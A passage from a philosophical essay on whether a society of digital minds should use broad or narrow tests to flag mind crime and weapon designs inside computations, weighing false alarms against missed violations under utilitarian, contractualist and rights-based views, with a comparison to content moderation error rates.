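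That defeats any argument for a broad rule based only on how many digital minds there will be, but not one based on how many victims each violation contains. If every mind got a thousand times more computing power, the number of possible victims could grow a thousandfold while the number of innocent thinkers stayed the same. Both sides should therefore look at the number of victims per violation, which population forecasts don't include.

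Another objection is that the argument from stakes could justify any restriction. Suppose somebody claims that planning lunch has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of creating 10²⁵ suffering minds. Multiplying these numbers gives 100,000 expected victims per lunch, so a society that trusted the multiplication would have to forbid planning lunch. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

A mind planning lunch doesn't have a star's worth of computing, so the chance that it creates 10²⁵ minds is effectively zero. Capping the estimated harm at what the hardware could support rules out many fanatical arguments, but not all of them, because some minds might have enough hardware.

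The possibility of vast harm can also count against a restriction. A broad cruelty clause might stop the ethicist from discovering that a common type of program suffers. Anyone who counts a tiny chance that a thought creates trillions of victims also has to count any tiny chance that forbidding it leaves trillions of victims undiscovered, though the two chances need not cancel out.

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore very small probabilities, but the society would have to apply any cut-off to its total risk, not to each episode separately. If each of its trillion daily episodes had a 1 in 10 billion chance of torturing somebody, ignoring each chance would mean ignoring about 100 tortured people a day.

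The objection from fanaticism is therefore persuasive when the whole case for a restriction depends on a probability that nobody can estimate, but weak when the danger is reasonably likely. If there were a one in ten chance that a widely used forecasting method involved torturing simulated people, restricting it would not require a fanatical argument.

If a legislature starts with the narrow predicate and broadens it only when the evidence gets worse, serious harm could occur before the change. LessWrong's entry argues that the scale of the possible disaster counts against tolerating mind crime "temporarily" while an AI works out how to avoid it, because a fast enough system could do tremendous harm in the meantime. The delay matters less in a society whose minds have only enough hardware to run themselves.

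### Choosing which mistakes to make

Social media companies already have to decide which mistakes they prefer. In March 2020, Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop people profiting from the pandemic. Its automated systems then blocked volunteers who were trying to organise mask-sewing, while some scammers' advertisements kept running. Evelyn Douek's *Governing Online Speech* (2021) uses this example to argue that some errors are inevitable when a platform moderates so much content. Facebook acted on over 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, so even a very low error rate would have produced many mistakes. Douek concludes that a company should decide openly what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of errors to prefer.

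Douek argues that dividing a huge platform into smaller ones wouldn't solve the problem, because the total volume of speech would be just as large. Similarly, a society that let each city choose its own predicate would still have to check a trillion episodes every day.

American free speech law has mostly preferred narrow rules. Douek quotes the legal scholar John Hart Ely's summary of its approach: "false-positives are not to be tolerated." In the flagging rule, that means making F very large. Adrian Vermeule, another legal scholar, objects that this ignores the harm done by speech the rules wrongly allow, and Douek agrees that online speech needs a more balanced approach. During the pandemic, companies knowingly accepted more mistakes than usual because they thought not moderating at all would be worse.

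Douek also points out that instead of removing a post, platforms can label it, show it to fewer people or make it harder to share. A company can reasonably offer someone less chance to object when it adds a link to her post than when it closes her account. Both ideas could help with a rule on thought. Suppose an authority responded to the broad predicate's extra flags with a measure that did a hundredth as much harm as an ordinary false alarm. Stopping each extra violation would then do as much harm as about 2.5 ordinary false alarms, instead of 254.

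The milder measure would also have to work. Holding back a mind's output could be enough for a weapons clause, but it wouldn't help a prisoner who was already suffering, so the cruelty clause has fewer mild measures available.

Removing a post is also much less serious than interrupting a thought, which limits what the comparison can justify. Attention to the whole system can hide the people who bear its mistakes. *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (Klonick, 2023) reports that Douek, in a later article, criticised the standard account of content moderation as preoccupied with high-profile individual decisions. The survivor whom a predicate flags every day would probably want some of that attention to individual decisions, because an acceptable average error rate does not help her.

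### Moral views that don't add up the errors

The figure of 254 is enough to decide whether to use the broad predicate only if harms to different individuals can be added. A utilitarian thinks they can, so she supports the broad predicate whenever a violation is more than 254 times as bad as a false alarm. She cares who suffers the false alarms only if suffering many of them makes each one worse.

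A contractualist asks whether anyone affected could reasonably reject the rule, and compares people's complaints one at a time. A prisoner who faces a minute of torture has a much stronger complaint than a novelist who loses a minute of thought. The number of novelists makes no difference, because none of them has a complaint as strong as the prisoner's. A contractualist might therefore support the broad predicate even if it caused a million brief interruptions for each extra violation it stopped.

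The answer can reverse if the false alarms all fall on the same 1% of the population. The prisoner's complaint must then be weighed against that of the survivor, who may have to show her worst memory to a stranger day after day for the rest of her life. Her complaint could easily be stronger than one about a minute of torture. If so, a contractualist would reject the broad predicate unless the authority found another way to protect her. This would hold even though a missed computation might contain a billion victims, because each victim's complaint would be no stronger than if she were the only one. Many people will find this hard to accept, and it is a familiar objection to views that don't add up different people's complaints.

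The prisoner's complaint is also unusual. He wouldn't exist without the violation, so he can't say that a broader rule would have given him a better life. But he can say that nobody was entitled to create him in order to hurt him, and that seems a sufficient complaint.

On a rights-based view, it matters who wrongs whom. Mendlow argues that punishing somebody for a thought wrongs that person, whatever good it does for others. He compares it with torture, where the victim's main complaint is that he has been wronged, not that torture produces unreliable information. An authority that wrongly penalised the historian therefore couldn't answer her complaint by pointing to the 39,000 extra violations it had stopped. A torturer of simulated people would have no such complaint, but the innocent people the authority interrupted while trying to stop him would.

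Rights can still give way in an emergency. In Mendlow's example, someone saves his boat from a storm by mooring it to another person's dock. He acts permissibly, but the owner still has a right to the dock, so the boater has to limit the damage and pay for whatever he couldn't avoid. Similarly, an authority that justifiably interrupts an innocent novelist would have to let her go as soon as possible and compensate her. If each false alarm entitled its victim to a day's pay, the broad predicate would cost the society about 1% of its wages and the narrow one about 0.01%. That would give the authority a good reason to look for a better predicate, which it lacks when other people bear the harm from its mistakes.

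### If nobody knows whether the prisoner can suffer

The calculation so far assumes that the society really has 100,000 violations a day. Suppose instead that simulated people appear to be in agony in 100,000 episodes a day, and experts think there is a 10% chance that such people can suffer. A utilitarian would multiply the harm by 10%, so the broad predicate would be worth having only if real torture were more than about 2,500 times as bad as a false alarm. At a 1% chance, torture would have to be more than about 25,000 times as bad.

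Doubt about whether simulated people of this type can suffer doesn't average out over many cases, because the answer is the same for all of them. If they can't suffer, all 100,000 episodes are harmless, and the broad predicate raises 10 million false alarms a day without preventing any suffering. If they can, the narrow predicate lets through 40,000 cases of real torture a day. Research that settled the question would be very valuable.

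It would be wrong to treat a 10% chance that a model is a person as either zero or certainty. LessWrong's entry points out that not knowing whether a model is a person gives us no right to conclude that it isn't one. But a rule based on a nonperson predicate comes close to treating the 10% as certainty, because the test flags whatever it can't clear.

Bostrom and Shulman think the quantity and quality of conscious experience can vary by degrees, and that significant consciousness requires significant computation and complexity. If they are right, a very simple simulated prisoner might suffer only slightly. The legislature could then give such cases less weight without deciding exactly where suffering begins.

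Doubt affects the other moral views differently. A contractualist who discounted the prisoner's complaint to a tenth might still think it stronger than a complaint about losing a minute. But a rights-based view usually requires good evidence before the authority interferes with anybody. With the broad predicate, only 1% of flags would be correct even if simulated people could suffer. If there is a 10% chance that they can, the chance that a flagged episode has a victim is about 1 in 1,000, which would hardly justify looking at the novelist. With the narrow predicate, the chance is about 1 in 27, which might justify asking her an urgent question.

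### Should the law treat the two harms differently?

There is a good argument for making the rule against harm inside the computation broader than the rule against harm outside it. The authority can still stop a weapon after somebody has designed it, so flagging the design prevents only the attacks that every later check would miss.

Suppose that every violation in the example is a weapon design, that one undetected designer in 100 attempts an attack, and that later checks stop 99% of the attempts. One missed design in 10,000 then leads to a successful attack. The broad predicate causes 254 extra false alarms for each extra design it stops, so it causes about 2.5 million extra false alarms for each attack it prevents. Without the later checks, the figure would be about 25,000.

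Even 2.5 million false alarms may be worth accepting. If each one takes away a day of thinking, together they take about 7,000 years. An attack that killed 1,000 people, each with 40 years left to live, would destroy 40,000 years of life, so a utilitarian would still choose the broad predicate to prevent it. She wouldn't if the attack killed only 100 people, because that would destroy 4,000 years. The later checks therefore greatly weaken the case for a broad weapons clause but don't eliminate it. They also offer the kind of less intrusive alternative that Mendlow would want the state to try first, since inspecting more shipments may save as many lives as flagging more thoughts.

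A simulated prisoner has no later checks to protect him. The crime begins as soon as he feels pain, so Duff's reason for waiting, that a person who hasn't yet begun a crime may still change his mind, doesn't protect the torturer.

Equal treatment of humans and digital minds also supports the distinction. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on, though they allow that practical reasons could sometimes justify treating them differently. A weapons clause on thought would restrict an emulated chemist but not an identical human chemist, though either could design the same weapon. A weapons rule that covered only outward acts could apply to both. A rule against creating simulated victims is easier to defend even if it applies only to digital minds, since human brains presumably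 don't create people who suffer.

However, the case for urgency is strongest for simulated suffering, where the test is least reliable. Chemists can agree on whether a procedure would produce a nerve agent, but nobody can reliably tell whether a simulated prisoner is in pain. A broad cruelty clause could therefore have a much higher false positive rate than a broad weapons clause. Flagging more finished episodes also wouldn't help a prisoner whose pain was already over. Because his suffering can't be undone, there is a stronger case for controlling who may create such beings and stopping the computation early than for reading more thoughts afterwards.

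Waiting until the last moment to intervene can also be too dangerous when weapons are involved. Mendlow notes that the law may punish preparations when the intended crime is unusually dangerous or difficult to detect, and building a weapon of mass killing may be both. One compromise is to wait for an outward sign before applying a broader test. Several American states may detain people they classify as sexually violent predators, but Mendlow points out that these laws require proof of earlier violent conduct. An authority could similarly apply the detail rule to the historian only after she ordered restricted chemicals, which most historians of chemical warfare never do.

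This compromise fails if an automated factory can build the weapon the night it receives the design. The authority could require such factories to wait a day before starting work on any new design, which would give inspectors time to look at it. Honest customers would wait longer for their deliveries, but nobody would interrupt their thinking.
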